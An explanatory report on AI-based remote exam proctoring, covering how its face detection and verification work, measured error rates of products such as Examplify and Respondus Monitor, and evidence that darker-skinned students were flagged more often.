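# Privacy, Consent and Fairness in AI-Based Remote Exam Proctoring

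## What is remote proctoring, and what does the software watch?

Remote proctoring is the supervision of an exam taken outside an exam hall, usually at home, through the candidate's own camera, microphone and computer. "Proctoring" is the American word for invigilation, the term British universities use. In a hall, an invigilator checks who has turned up, walks between the desks and looks out for notes, phones and whispering. In a remote exam, software does part of this job using video of the candidate's face, sound from the room and a record of what happens on the screen. Students, universities and regulators have argued about the software's privacy and fairness since 2020, when the pandemic closed exam halls and universities quickly bought it.

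### Live, recorded and automated proctoring

*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) divides remote proctoring into three types. In live proctoring, a person watches the student over video during the exam. In recorded proctoring, the system stores video and activity logs, and someone reviews them later. In automated proctoring, the software marks moments it treats as suspicious for a person to review. Each mark is called a flag.

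Most products mix the three. *A Systematic-Narrative Review of Online Proctoring Systems* (Heinrich, 2025) compared the public descriptions of 33 commercial systems and found that most offered both live supervision and later review. Of the 24 systems whose makers gave enough detail to judge, 21 raised automated flags. A live proctor may therefore be working from the software's flags as well as the video.

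Whether people or software make the decisions matters more than what a system is called. Ten of the systems clearly left alerts and decisions to people. Three (HirePro, IRIS Invigilation and Proctorstone) advertised some form of automated decision, which for Heinrich includes refusing a student entry or ending the exam early. Most of the other descriptions were vague about who decides, and Heinrich, who worked from the vendors' websites, could not test the products. ProctorU, a large proctoring company, stopped selling a software-only service in May 2021 and switched to live human proctors, citing its data and concerns about fairness, according to eCampus News' *ProctorU ends use of software-driven online proctoring* (2021). Talview has moved toward more automation, with an AI agent that deals with the student directly during the exam.

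### One exam from start to finish

A student at an American university who takes a final exam with Respondus Monitor, one of the most common proctoring products, probably had little choice about using it. In the survey reported in *Examining the Examiners* (2021), 97% of students said they had to take an online proctored exam.

Students first have to install the software. Respondus Monitor runs on top of LockDown Browser, a special browser that takes over the computer during the exam. *Inclusive Use of Proctoring Technology*, by Iturbe-LaGrave and Gentile-Mathew, two teaching specialists at the University of Denver, describes how it works. The exam fills the screen, and the student cannot minimise it or leave until it is submitted. Copying, pasting, printing, screen capture, messaging programs and remote desktops all stop working. Other companies use a browser extension that the student can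 delete afterwards. Many of these tools plug into Canvas or Blackboard, the platforms where students already find their readings and grades, and *Examining the Examiners* points out that this makes them look like ordinary course software.

The student then completes a startup check before the exam opens. The instructor chooses the steps from a menu, and the student may have to look into the webcam, hold up an identity card and film the surroundings. *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?* (Coghlan, Miller and Paterson, 2020) also mentions programs that analyse the rhythm in which students type their own names, and one that can request fingerprints. Proctortrack has used knuckle scans.

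The film of the surroundings is the room scan. The student turns the laptop or camera through a full circle, so that a proctor or a later reviewer can look for notes, phones, relatives and housemates. Some systems add a second camera to keep the whole room in view. (American courts have had to consider whether a public university's room scan amounts to a search of the home.)

Throughout the exam, the system records webcam video, sound, the contents of the screen, keystrokes and mouse movements, depending on the product and its settings. The simplest automated checks on these data detect whether a face is in the picture, whether there is a second face, and whether the student has switched to another window. Others estimate where the student is looking or try to separate speech from background noise. One product, ExamOnline, extracts lip and eye movements. Coghlan and colleagues explain that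 developers can train such systems on thousands of videos, so that the software learns which head and eye movements appear to accompany suspicious behaviour. The standard example is repeatedly glancing away from the screen, which people also do when they think.

If the webcam has trouble finding the student's face, Respondus Monitor displays a warning, and the student can try to fix the lighting or sit differently. The warning distracts the student during the exam, but the software does not lock anyone out at this stage, even if the problem continues.

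After the exam, the instructor receives a report that shows the recording with flagged segments marked and rates the whole session low, medium or high. This rating, called the priority score, is meant to help the instructor decide which recordings to review first. The instructor can then watch the flagged moments and decide whether anything happened. Iturbe-LaGrave and Gentile-Mathew advise instructors to tell students plainly that a flag does not mean they have cheated. A missing-face flag, for instance, means only that the software could not find a face in that stretch of video. The student may have left the room, or a lamp behind the chair may have made the face hard to detect.

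What happens next depends on the university. The instructor can drop the matter or, if they suspect cheating, refer the student to the institution's misconduct process, where the recording may serve as evidence. Swissnex (2022), the Swiss network for science and innovation abroad, advised universities to train teaching staff in the limits of the software and to settle beforehand how they would decide such cases. That advice matters because human review is the main safeguard. Companies cite it when critics complain about errors. In 2020, for example, Proctorio's then chief executive, Mike Olsen, stressed that the tools flag behaviour to universities and do not identify cheaters. The safeguard works only if the instructor watches the video and keeps an open mind, even though the software has already marked it as suspicious.

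### Finding a face and checking whose it is

In public arguments about proctoring, "facial recognition" often refers to two different operations. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face, without identifying the person. A camera does this when it draws a box around each face before taking a picture. Face verification determines whether the face on camera belongs to the same person as a reference photograph. The software turns each face into a set of measurements and calculates how closely the two sets match.

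(There is a third operation, searching a whole database for a match to an unknown face. This is what many people picture when they hear "facial recognition", and an exam rarely calls for it, since the student has already given a name.)

The exam platform WISEflow uses facial verification. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Automated proctoring software*, it takes a reference photo at the start and extracts biometric values from it with an Amazon algorithm. During the exam, it takes more photos at irregular intervals and compares them with the first. The supervisor sees a measure of how similar they are and can open the photos after the exam. Honorlock and Proctorio, by contrast, say on their websites that they use only face detection. Similarly, the Denver specialists report that Respondus Monitor neither saves biometric facial data to a database nor compares faces with an existing one.

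Detection and verification fail in different ways. In a missed detection, the software counts a student who is in plain view as absent, which usually leads to a warning or a flag. When verification fails, the software finds the student's face but classifies it as someone else's, which looks like impersonation and may keep the student out of the exam. The privacy questions also differ, because verification needs a stored template of a particular person's face and detection does not. But "detection only" describes just one of the checks, so a product that never identifies the student can still record two hours of video in their bedroom and analyse where they look.

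Even error messages can blur the distinction between detecting a face and recognizing it. In 2020, a law student, Areeb Khan, tried to sign in to a practice bar exam in New York through a program called Examplify, which displayed the message "Due to poor lighting we are unable to identify your face." Khan added lamps, then tried the bathroom, the brightest room in the apartment, and began to suspect that dark skin was the problem. Khan got in only after days of messaging customer service. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* described this as a recognition failure, and it may have been. But the message didn't show whether the software had failed to find a face or had found one and failed to match it. Measurements are needed to determine how often each kind of failure happens, and to whom.

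### How the industry grew

Computer-based proctoring is older than the pandemic. Heinrich dates the first systems to the early 2000s, while Coghlan and colleagues date the first software platforms to 2008. Early customers included massive open online courses, whose students might live anywhere. For years, a live proctor usually watched students over a video link. Automated methods spread during the 2010s.

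The market research firm ListEdTech counted 900 new installations at American colleges in 2020, nearly twice the annual average of the previous five years, in *Proctoring Solutions*. Its data cover more than 3,500 installations at 1,800 institutions between 2010 and 2022, so the pandemic sped up a market that was already substantial. The number of exams grew faster than the number of customers. Proctorio reported supervising over five times as many exams in 2020 as in 2019. *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (Balash, Korkes and colleagues, 2023) gives a larger estimate, growth of 720%, but it comes from an analysis of user reviews of the companies' Chrome browser extensions, and students who are angry about an exam may well write more reviews.

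In April 2020, the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE polled its members, and 54% of institutions said they used remote proctoring. Respondus led the market, well ahead of ProctorU and Proctorio. That November, Royce Kimmons and George Veletsianos searched the websites of 2,155 American and Canadian colleges for the names of the five leading services. Their EDUCAUSE Review article, *Proctoring Software in Higher Ed*, reports that 63% of the sites mentioned at least one. The share was 66% in the United States and 39% in Canada, where hardly any Quebec sites mentioned one.

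The 63% figure includes any institution with some connection to a proctoring company, so it probably overstates how many were filming students. One of the search terms was "Respondus", and that company also sells LockDown Browser, which can run without a camera. The University of Victoria in British Columbia, for example, supported the browser but refused to approve Respondus Monitor. A mention on a website also doesn't show whether one department or the whole campus used the product.

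Admissions tests, English-language tests and professional qualifications, as well as university exams, have all gone remote at some point. Exam software became especially widespread in law. *Watching the watchers* (2022) found that four software suites covered over 93% of the top 180 American law schools and every state bar exam, and that Examplify alone covered 55% of the schools. Proctoring is also common in nursing, where some instructors told Balash and colleagues that they had no choice about it because the standardised tests in their field came only from companies that required it.

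### How widely universities and examiners use it now

Recent figures from outside the industry are scarce, partly because the companies do not publish lists of the institutions that use their products. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment* is unusually detailed. It reports that 34% of the university's students used Proctorio at the peak in spring 2021, and 21% still did in fall 2023, when only 6% of instructors and 5% of courses were using it, mostly in the business school. A few large courses can therefore put a fifth of a student body on camera, and a survey of instructors will make proctoring look rarer than it is for students. Boulder decided not to renew its campus-wide licence when it ran out in August 2024, though the business school kept the software.

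High-stakes exams moved more clearly back towards in-person testing in 2026. In January, 39% of candidates for the LSAT, the American law school admissions test, sat it online and 61% chose a test centre, according to FindLaw. From August, the Law School Admission Council, which owns the test, required nearly everyone to come in person. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global accountancy body based in Britain, ended most of its remote exams in March. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said very few high-stakes exams still allowed remote invigilation, according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*.

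Remote proctoring is still gaining customers for ordinary course exams, despite the withdrawal from high-stakes testing. In October 2026, the exam-preparation company UWorld added Respondus Monitor to the platform it sells to nursing schools (UWorld, 2026). This comes from a vendor's announcement, which gives no usage figures.

### The case for remote exams

The strongest argument for remote exams is access. Coghlan and colleagues, who criticize much else about the technology, accept that remote exams can help students who live far away or have limited mobility, and that exams available day or night suit parents. ACCA students made the same point about access when they lost the remote option. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, some students said that Northern Ireland had only one exam centre and that Devon and Cornwall had none, and one student faced a round trip of 280 miles. But a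 remote exam requires a working webcam, a steady connection and a quiet room, which not every student has.

Cost is a weaker argument for remote proctoring than it first appears. Universities can save on halls and invigilators, but they have to pay for licences, and Boulder gave rising licence fees as one reason for dropping Proctorio. Students often pay the proctoring company themselves.

Undetected cheating also harms students who do not cheat. It devalues their grades, and where class rank matters, it makes them choose between honesty and their own interest. Fairness to students was among the most common reasons that instructors gave Balash and colleagues for using proctoring. This argument holds only if the software deters or catches cheats and does not accuse honest students.

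A remote exam may not need a camera. In the same survey, of 125 instructors at one American university, 79% went without proctoring tools in 2020/21, and many switched to open-book exams or projects. That switch is harder for a professional body that must certify thousands of candidates with one standard exam. ACCA and the Law School Admission Council still kept a remote option for candidates with certain medical needs and those with no test centre within reach.

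## How do the face checks work, and how often do they fail?

Proctoring software analyses webcam video as still images. It must find the student's face in each image before it can estimate where the student is looking or check who they are, so a mistake in finding the face can cause errors in the later steps. How often the checks fail depends heavily on the images. The face model inside Examplify, the law-exam program, wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of genuine matches in a test on one set of photographs and 22% on another.

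### From a video frame to a flag

A face detector first scans the image for regions that resemble a face, gives each one a confidence score and discards those below a cut-off. If nothing is left, the software treats the student as absent. Detectors can be very small, which suits old laptops. OpenCV, a free library of vision software, includes one that is 338 kilobytes, smaller than many phone photographs. Wang and Feng's *DNN-based Face Detection And Recognition* reports that this detector scored 0.83 on the easy images in a standard collection of photographs and 0.71 on the hard ones, where 1 would be perfect.

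Next, the software locates landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the edge of the jaw. The free package face-api.js marks 68 of them, according to its description on Socket, a site that catalogues code packages. The software can use these points to rotate and crop the picture so that the eyes are always in the same place, which makes faces easier to compare. A hand, hair or a mask over some of the points can disrupt all the later steps.

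Software can also use the landmarks to estimate head direction. When a student turns, the tip of the nose shifts toward one edge of the face and the far cheek narrows. The software can fit these changes to a 3D model of a head to estimate the angle. Gaze is harder to estimate because the eyes can move while the head stays still. The software has to judge where the iris sits between the corners of the eye, and the whole eye may be only a few dozen pixels wide in a webcam image. It then applies a rule to the angles, such as recording an event whenever the student looks away from the screen for more than a few seconds. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *A Two-Stage, Object-Centric Deep Learning Framework for Robust Exam Cheating Detection*, call such methods "inherently brittle". Lighting, camera placement and partly hidden faces all affect them.

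If the product also verifies identity, a neural network converts the face into a list of numbers, 128 of them in face-api.js. The network is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people. The software then calculates the distance between the lists for the webcam image and a reference photograph, and declares a match if the distance is below a threshold. ExamSoft's *Exam ID* (2023) explains that Examplify sets its reference the first time a student logs in.

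A proctoring product can compare faces even if it never checks identity documents by computer. Respondus lists a flag for when someone other than the person who started the exam appears. To raise it, the software must somehow compare faces within the recording, even if, as the Denver specialists reported, it does not compare students with a database.

HackerRank, which sells coding tests to employers, has published its rules for face flags in the summary of a bias audit. Its software raises a no-face flag only when it finds no face in 90% of the images from a session, but one image with two faces is enough for a multiple-face flag (HackerRank, 2024). Another vendor's help page, *Understanding Automated Proctoring Annotations*, warns that software can mistake a poster on the wall or glare from glasses for a second face.

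Respondus Monitor combines its flags into the priority score, which draws on the webcam video, the computer and its connection, and what the student does in the exam, such as leaving early. A badly lit room can generate several flags: the student missing from the frame, low face detection overall, and repeated lighting alerts. If the student turns the alerts off, that is also flagged. Respondus mentions weights and adjustments but gives no figures for them, so an outsider cannot tell how much poor lighting adds to the score.

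Instructors can choose between relaxed, standard and strict sensitivity. The strict setting adds a flag for a partly missing face, while the relaxed one depends less on finding a face and more on whether anyone is in the picture. According to a notice by McKinney (2024) on the University of Central Arkansas website, the scores and rankings change immediately when an instructor switches the setting on the results page. The same recording can therefore get a different rating after the exam.

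### Why one threshold cannot remove both errors

Identity checks can go wrong in two ways. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that the software wrongly rejects, an error that harms honest students. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts as a match, which lets a stand-in sit the exam.

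Suppose a new haircut and bad light give a student's webcam image a distance of 0.55 from the photograph on file, while a cousin's image has a distance of only 0.50. A threshold of 0.6 accepts both and a threshold of 0.45 rejects both, but no threshold accepts the student and rejects the cousin. Over thousands of comparisons, two images of the same person usually have a smaller distance than images of two strangers, but the ranges overlap. Raising the threshold therefore rejects fewer genuine students but accepts more impostors, and lowering it does the opposite. To reduce both errors, the developer needs clearer images or a model that is better at telling people apart.

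Researchers sometimes summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, the error level at which the false match rate and the false non-match rate are equal. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tests general-purpose AI models on face matching, tries 201 thresholds to find it. An exam provider has no particular reason to use the threshold where the rates are equal, since the two errors harm different people. Security standards give more weight to keeping impostors out. NIST, the American standards agency, and FIDO, an industry alliance, require a false match rate of at most 0.01% and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software.

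The few strangers who still pass a stricter threshold are the ones who look most like the student, so human reviewers are left with harder cases. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) found that people had more trouble spotting false matches as the threshold became stricter.

A threshold that works well for one set of pictures may not suit another. For the same small OpenCV model, Wang and Feng list a similarity threshold of 0.363 for a standard benchmark and 0.275 for a version with larger differences in pose. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports that different groups of people also typically reach the same false match rate at different thresholds, although real systems often use one threshold for everybody. It also reports a consensus among researchers that face recognition is less accurate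 for women, who often have higher rates of both kinds of error.

### The test of Examplify's face model

In *Watching the watchers*, Ben Burgess and three colleagues reverse-engineered Examplify and found that it uses face-api.js with ready-made models that anyone can download. They compared face-api.js with four well-known face recognition models (FaceNet, VGG-Face, OpenFace and ArcFace), which they chose for their accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the benchmark researchers use most.

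To imitate a check against an identity card, the team took the earliest picture of each person as the reference in most of the collections and compared it with up to 50 later pictures of the same person. The gap in time matters because an American driving licence photograph is replaced only every 5.7 years on average. To measure false matches, they compared each reference with pictures of 50 other people. The results for face-api.js were as follows.

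| Image set | Kind of picture | False non-match rate | False match rate | False non-match rate, Black subjects | False non-match rate, White subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II | Mugshots | 0.66% | 21% | 0.57% | 1.1% |
| Multi-PIE | Studio pictures | 9.2% | 19% | Not compared | Not compared |
| LFWA+ | Uncontrolled photographs | 22% | 0.69% | 23% | 22% |
| VGGFace2 | Photographs from image searches | 14% | 0.42% | 20% | 13% |

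Burgess and colleagues emphasise an average false non-match rate of 11.47%, which is the unweighted mean of the four rates in the third column. It is a poor forecast of how many students will fail the check. Without LFWA+, the mean would be 8%. Photographs from the web vary more in age, pose and quality than two pictures of a student at a desk, and mugshots vary less. The team also tested the model separately from ExamSoft's servers, and a student who fails the check can adjust the lighting and try again.

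The false match rates are just as troubling for an exam provider. On the mugshots, face-api.js accepted about one stranger in five, and it did not come close to the standards' 0.01% limit on any of the four sets. The other models did not solve the problem. VGG-Face rejected only 1.9% to 4.1% of genuine pairs, but it accepted between 42% and 83% of strangers. Burgess and colleagues called models like this "little more than security theatre". ArcFace had a much lower false match rate of 0.54% on LFWA+, but it rejected 24% of genuine pairs.

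How much a rejection matters depends on whether the student can still take the exam. Burgess and colleagues describe the initial check as a "gate keeper" that decides this, and Areeb Khan's days of messaging customer service in 2020 fit that description. But according to ExamSoft's 2023 leaflet, students who fail can carry on, and staff will review the failed check later. ExamSoft also lets faculty give out a code that bypasses the check. Under these arrangements, an honest student who is wrongly rejected may still be able to take the exam, though the error puts them under suspicion.

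#### Turning the head and moving the lamp

If the institution turns the feature on, Examplify can silently repeat the comparison during the exam, when the student is no longer posing for a photograph. To test how this affects the comparison, the team used Multi-PIE, a set of pictures of 337 people taken from many angles and in different light.

Face-api.js had a false non-match rate of about 1% when the face was turned 15 degrees from the camera, and the rate stayed below 6% up to 45 degrees. At 60 degrees it was 7% to one side and 10% to the other, at 75 degrees it was 32% and 42%, and in full profile it reached about 80%. ArcFace, one of the stronger models on ordinary benchmarks, failed on more than half the comparisons at 45 degrees. Face-api.js, the older and simpler package, was therefore less likely to wrongly reject a student who glances sideways at a page of notes. Some of the failures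 at steep angles occur because facial landmarks are hidden, so these figures do not only measure how well a model tells people apart.

Lighting had a less regular effect. Face-api.js rejected 17% of genuine pairs under one of the two most extreme conditions, but only 2.9% under its mirror image. It rejected 7.2% and 8.2% under two milder conditions. Burgess and colleagues conclude that performance varies a great deal in bad light, and note that an exam can begin in daylight and end after dark. Facial expressions such as smiling, squinting and screaming made little difference. Neither did a longer gap between studio sessions, so a more recent reference photograph would probably not have helped much.

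#### Racial differences

The racial gap in face-api.js's errors changed direction depending on the image set. As the table shows, the software wrongly rejected Black subjects more often than White subjects on VGGFace2, and rejected both groups at nearly the same rate on LFWA+. On the mugshots, it wrongly rejected White subjects more often, although both rates were low.

Other models showed the same reversal. ArcFace's rejection rates on VGGFace2 were 34% for Black subjects and 21% for White subjects, but on MORPH-II they were 11% and 13%. ArcFace's highest rate on the MORPH-II mugshots was for Asian subjects, at 23%, whereas face-api.js rejected almost none of them there. VGG-Face had lower rates for Black than for White subjects on all three sets. The team left Multi-PIE out of this comparison because it had too few people from some groups.

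Earlier research suggests that image quality explains part of the reversal. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* cites a large NIST study in which White subjects had more false non-matches in mugshot-quality images and Black subjects had more in lower-quality ones. Home webcam images are probably closer to the lower-quality ones, which makes the VGGFace2 gap the more worrying result for exams. But that is a guess, and the labels in these collections record race, not skin tone. Recordings of real exams are better evidence on whether the software treats darker-skinned students differently.

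### Small error rates over a whole exam

Proctoring software may check a student's identity dozens of times during an exam, compared with once or twice in an exam hall, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose that each check has a 2% chance of wrongly failing an honest student, and that it runs 30 times. If the checks are independent, the student's chance of passing all of them is 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 45%. In general, for *n* independent checks with error rate *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

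The face-visibility check in YouTestMe's *How to Ensure Secure Online Tests with Facial Recognition* runs every 10 seconds, or 720 times in a two-hour exam. Even if each check had only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a student would have a 51% chance of at least one during the exam, assuming errors are independent.

Real checks are not independent, however. If a lamp behind the chair, the camera angle or a head covering makes one check fail, it will probably make the next one fail too. Errors therefore cluster on particular students, which the average error rate does not show.

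If 100 honest students each go through 30 face checks with a 2% error rate, there will be about 60 false alarms. If the errors are random, about 45 students will get at least one false alarm, and hardly anyone will get more than three. But the same 60 could come from four students whose checks fail half the time, with about 15 false alarms each and none for the other 96 students. The university would see a 2% error rate in both cases.

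Support staff for Respondus Monitor evidently see this pattern. Respondus' *A large number of Missing flags in the video analysis* tells instructors that when a few students have many "Missing" flags, the light or surroundings may have made them appear absent. An instructor who has not read that page could easily suspect misconduct instead, since 15 flags look more suspicious than one.

Rules that require repeated failures reduce false flags from random errors, but not from errors that keep affecting the same candidates. Under HackerRank's 90% rule, occasional misses will almost never lead to a no-face flag, but a candidate whose face the software misses almost all the time will get one in every test. That candidate then has to rely on reviewers, who have biases of their own. *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* found that proctors were less likely to report rule violations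 by test takers whose nationality was similar to their own.

### What newer models have changed

Face recognition has improved a lot since face-api.js was released. NIST runs a continuing test of face-comparison algorithms submitted by companies. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported on a newcomer that ranked 112th among more than 350 entries in its best category, border photographs. Even this algorithm failed to match photos of the same person only 1.08% of the time, at a setting where it wrongly matched different people one time in a million. By comparison, face-api.js accepted about one stranger in five on two of the four image sets it was tested on.

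Benchmark results should be read with some caution. Face-api.js has an accuracy of 99.38% on LFW, according to Socket, yet it rejected 22% of genuine pairs on LFWA+, which comes from the same source as LFW. The tests used different pairs and may have used different thresholds, but a student could not have predicted the second result from the first. Current small models also lose accuracy on harder pictures. The model that Wang and Feng describe scores 99.60% on LFW, 93.95% on a version with larger age gaps and 91.05% on a version with larger differences in pose. The same people can also appear in both the training pictures and the test. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) found that this overlap inflates accuracy at strict thresholds by an order of magnitude.

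A good matching algorithm is also only one part of a product. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five systems on 3,991 people, who photographed themselves and their identity cards with their own mobile devices. Four systems wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of people, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. At least three of the five used algorithms that NIST had tested. One system rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than average, while the most accurate system showed no significant difference between groups.

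These were not exam products, and the figures include failures to read the card or to confirm that a live person was present, so they cannot be compared directly with the false non-match rates above. They still show how much can go wrong at home that a laboratory score does not measure.

Some developers are trying to avoid face measurements. Le and colleagues built a research system that finds each person in an exam-room picture and classifies the whole figure as cheating or normal. It wrongly flagged 152 of 5,057 normal images, or 3%. That may be acceptable for a single picture, but false flags would accumulate over the repeated checks of a long exam. The team also shuffled pictures from ten sources before dividing them into training and test sets, so very similar frames may have ended up in both. The system could therefore do worse in an unfamiliar room.

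### What the vendors publish

No major proctoring company appears to publish a current error rate for its face checks in live exams. Respondus comes closest to giving one. Florida Gulf Coast University's *Respondus Monitor Enhancements* (2023) reports that the company replaced its vision software that year, so tests from the pandemic years describe an older product. Baylor University's *Enhanced Flagging for Respondus Monitor* (2024) repeats the company's later claim that it had cut false positive flags by 80% in a year. The claim doesn't include the starting rate, so the fall could have been from 5% to 1% or from 50% to 10%.

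Respondus' approach is sensible. *Why We Do Our Own Machine Learning* says the company trains its models on proctoring video, which is shot indoors on cheap cameras, and tests each new model across ages, genders and skin tones, and on people wearing glasses or head coverings. Its *Algorithm Fairness* also offers a white paper about an evaluation on Casual Conversations, a research collection of videos. A university would still need results from its own kind of exam, broken down by student as well as by image, to know whether a few students accounted for most of the errors.

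Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight* says that outside auditors have examined the company's AI since 2019 and found "no measurable bias", and that current and prospective partners can see the reports. The page gives no error rates. It mainly responds to a 2021 test that used FairFace, a collection of photographs balanced by race. In that test, face detectors that behaved identically to Proctorio's missed 57% of the faces labelled Black, according to Slashdot's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms To Detect Faces*. Proctorio objects that FairFace contains children, cartoons and partly hidden faces, and no webcam images.

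HackerRank also used FairFace, in June 2024, and got a very different result. Its audit summary reports a pass rate of 1.000 for every racial group and both sexes, which suggests that detectors have become much better at finding faces in such photographs. But Proctorio's objection also applies to this result. The auditor warned that the test data were limited in amount and quality, and a detector that finds nearly every face in FairFace may still fail to detect a student sitting in front of a bright window.

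## Are students with darker skin flagged more often?

At the University of Louisville in Kentucky, students with the darkest skin received about five times as many flags from Respondus Monitor as students with the lightest. This is the best evidence from real exams, but it covers only 357 students and one product in autumn 2020. Less direct evidence includes a 2021 test of face detectors on photographs and a complaint by a student in Amsterdam, which a Dutch equality body first found plausible but later rejected.

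### The Louisville study

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) uses the reports that Respondus Monitor gave instructors after one exam in each of four large science and technology courses. The reports list each student's flags and priority score, and the share of the exam during which the software detected a face. Instructors use these numbers to decide whose recording to watch, so the data is more informative than another test on stock photographs.

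A trained researcher classified each student's skin tone by comparing the photograph the student took at the start of the exam with an expanded version of the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard chart of skin tones. The researcher chose one of six categories, which the team then merged into three groups.

| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
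| All flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of the exam with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| Share of the exam flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |

The darker group averaged 4.88 more flags than the lighter group, and 3.96 of those extra flags were for a face missing from the frame. So the gap comes mainly from face detection rather than from other triggers, such as a second person in the picture. Students in the darker group were also 5.6 times as likely as those in the lighter group to get a rarer flag, for exams in which the software finds no face for a significant part of the time.

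Most students (82%) got a low priority score, while 5% got a medium score and 13% a high one. Students in the darker-skin group were significantly more likely to get a medium or high score than those in the other two groups.

The averages probably overstate how often a typical student in the darker group was flagged, because a few students can receive many flags. One student in the study had 57, enough to add 1.4 to the average of a group of 41. But the team's significance tests compare students' ranks instead of averages, so one or two extreme cases could not have produced the result.

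#### Race and sex

The team also compared students by self-reported race. On the main measures, the only two groups that differed significantly were Black and White students. The software flagged Black students for 2.80 minutes on average and White students for 0.85 minutes. It also detected Black students' faces for less of the exam and gave these students higher priority scores, averaging 1.60 against 1.23 for White students on what is evidently a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

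Sex alone made little difference. The software detected men's faces for slightly less of the exam than women's, although earlier research on face analysis had mostly found more errors for women. But when Yoder-Himes and colleagues looked at sex and skin tone together, women in the darker group had 4.36 times as many flags as women in the medium group and 5.6 times as many as women in the lighter group. The researchers conclude that women with the darkest skin face the greatest bias, much more than men with similar skin do.

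The comparison with men is less reliable than the other results. The group with darker skin included 24 women but only 17 men, so even a large gap may not reach statistical significance. Face detection was almost as poor for these men (81% of the exam) as for the women (78%). The women in this group also had significantly more flags for internet interruptions than any other group, which may explain part of their total.

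### Could something other than the software explain the gap?

Differences in students' behaviour, rooms or equipment might have caused the extra flags. To check, the team watched the 298 recordings still available.

They saw signs of possible cheating in 12 recordings, counting doubtful cases as no cheating. None of the 12 students was Black and nine were White. Ten were in the medium group, so at most two were in the darker group. That is too few to compare cheating rates between groups, but it makes visible cheating a very unlikely explanation for the gap. (Respondus Monitor had given eight of the 12 a low priority score.)

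Neither noise nor movement differed significantly by skin tone, race or sex. Many students leaned their heads on their hands, sat so close that the camera cut off their chins, or went out of view for a while. But the team recorded only whether each student did these things. A student who bent down once to pick up a pen counted the same as one who slouched below the camera for half the exam, so the check could have missed a difference in how long students' faces were hidden.

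Equipment does not seem to explain much either. Most students in every group used laptops. Flags for a reduced video frame rate, a sign of a slow connection, did not differ by skin tone. Flags for internet interruptions were slightly more common in the group with darker skin, but they were rare and did not differ by race. The study has little data on the worst connections, because students who had them often had no recording to analyze.

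Students in the darker and medium groups more often had the light behind or beside them, while students in the lighter group more often faced it. The p-value was 0.0322, so a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if lighting and skin tone were unrelated. Yoder-Himes and colleagues argue that such a weak pattern may not explain such a large gap in flags, but a p-value does not measure how much of the gap lighting accounts for. Two of their other findings support their argument better. The direction of the light had no significant relation to flags across the whole student population, and it did not differ significantly by race, even though the software detected Black students' faces much less often than White students'.

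A dim room makes skin look darker in a photograph and makes a face harder to detect. Some students may therefore have been put in the darker group because of their lighting, which would link measured skin tone to flags even if the detector worked equally well on all skin. The results by race are a useful check because lighting cannot change the race that students report. Black students were still flagged for more than three times as many minutes as White students.

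The skin-tone ratings were also imprecise. A second researcher rated 40 of the images and chose the same category as the first only 47% of the time, though the two were within one category of each other 97.5% of the time. Most disagreements involved categories 3 and 4, which the team merged into the medium group, so many would not have affected the results. Random errors in the other ratings would usually make a real gap look smaller.

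A bigger weakness is that the team tested one factor at a time. If one of the four courses had a longer exam, stricter settings and more darker-skinned students than the others, the difference between courses would look like a difference between skin tones. With 41 students in the darker group, such effects would have been hard to separate.

The study is therefore strong evidence that Respondus Monitor flagged Black and darker-skinned students more often in these courses, and that cheating was not the reason. It is weaker evidence on how much of the gap came from the detector alone and how much from its poor performance in certain lighting. Engineers need to know the difference, but students are flagged in both cases. Software that works with a window behind a light-skinned student but fails with the same window behind a dark-skinned one still treats the two students unequally.

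#### What the extra flags led to

Yoder-Himes and colleagues did not collect data on whether instructors accused anyone because of these flags. According to a report from the university's planning office, Respondus Monitor was never the main way instructors identified the cheating they reported, and it provided supporting evidence in only three cases. However, instructors told the team informally that they often used such software as their main way of spotting cheating but rarely took the cases to a misconduct committee, so official records may miss most of them.

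Extra flags matter even if the instructor dismisses every one, because someone has to watch the recording first. Advising instructors to look more carefully at flags on darker-skinned students may prevent false accusations, but it also subjects those students to more scrutiny. The team also worries about stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse when reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. A warning that the software cannot see your face might be such a reminder, but the study did not measure whether it affected anyone's marks.

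Some colleges have treated the problem as real without waiting for more research. The Denver specialists Iturbe-LaGrave and Gentile-Mathew tell staff that face detection in proctoring has trouble with darker skin tones, which they attribute mostly to lighting. Columbus State Community College in Ohio goes further and tells instructors not to use Respondus Monitor's flags when considering academic dishonesty. It lists skin tone among its reasons and asks instructors to use test scores instead to decide whether to review the video.

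The Louisville figures also predate Respondus Monitor's new vision software, and Respondus has since said that its face detection works even in very dark rooms. If so, the gap may be much smaller today, since most of it came from missed detections.

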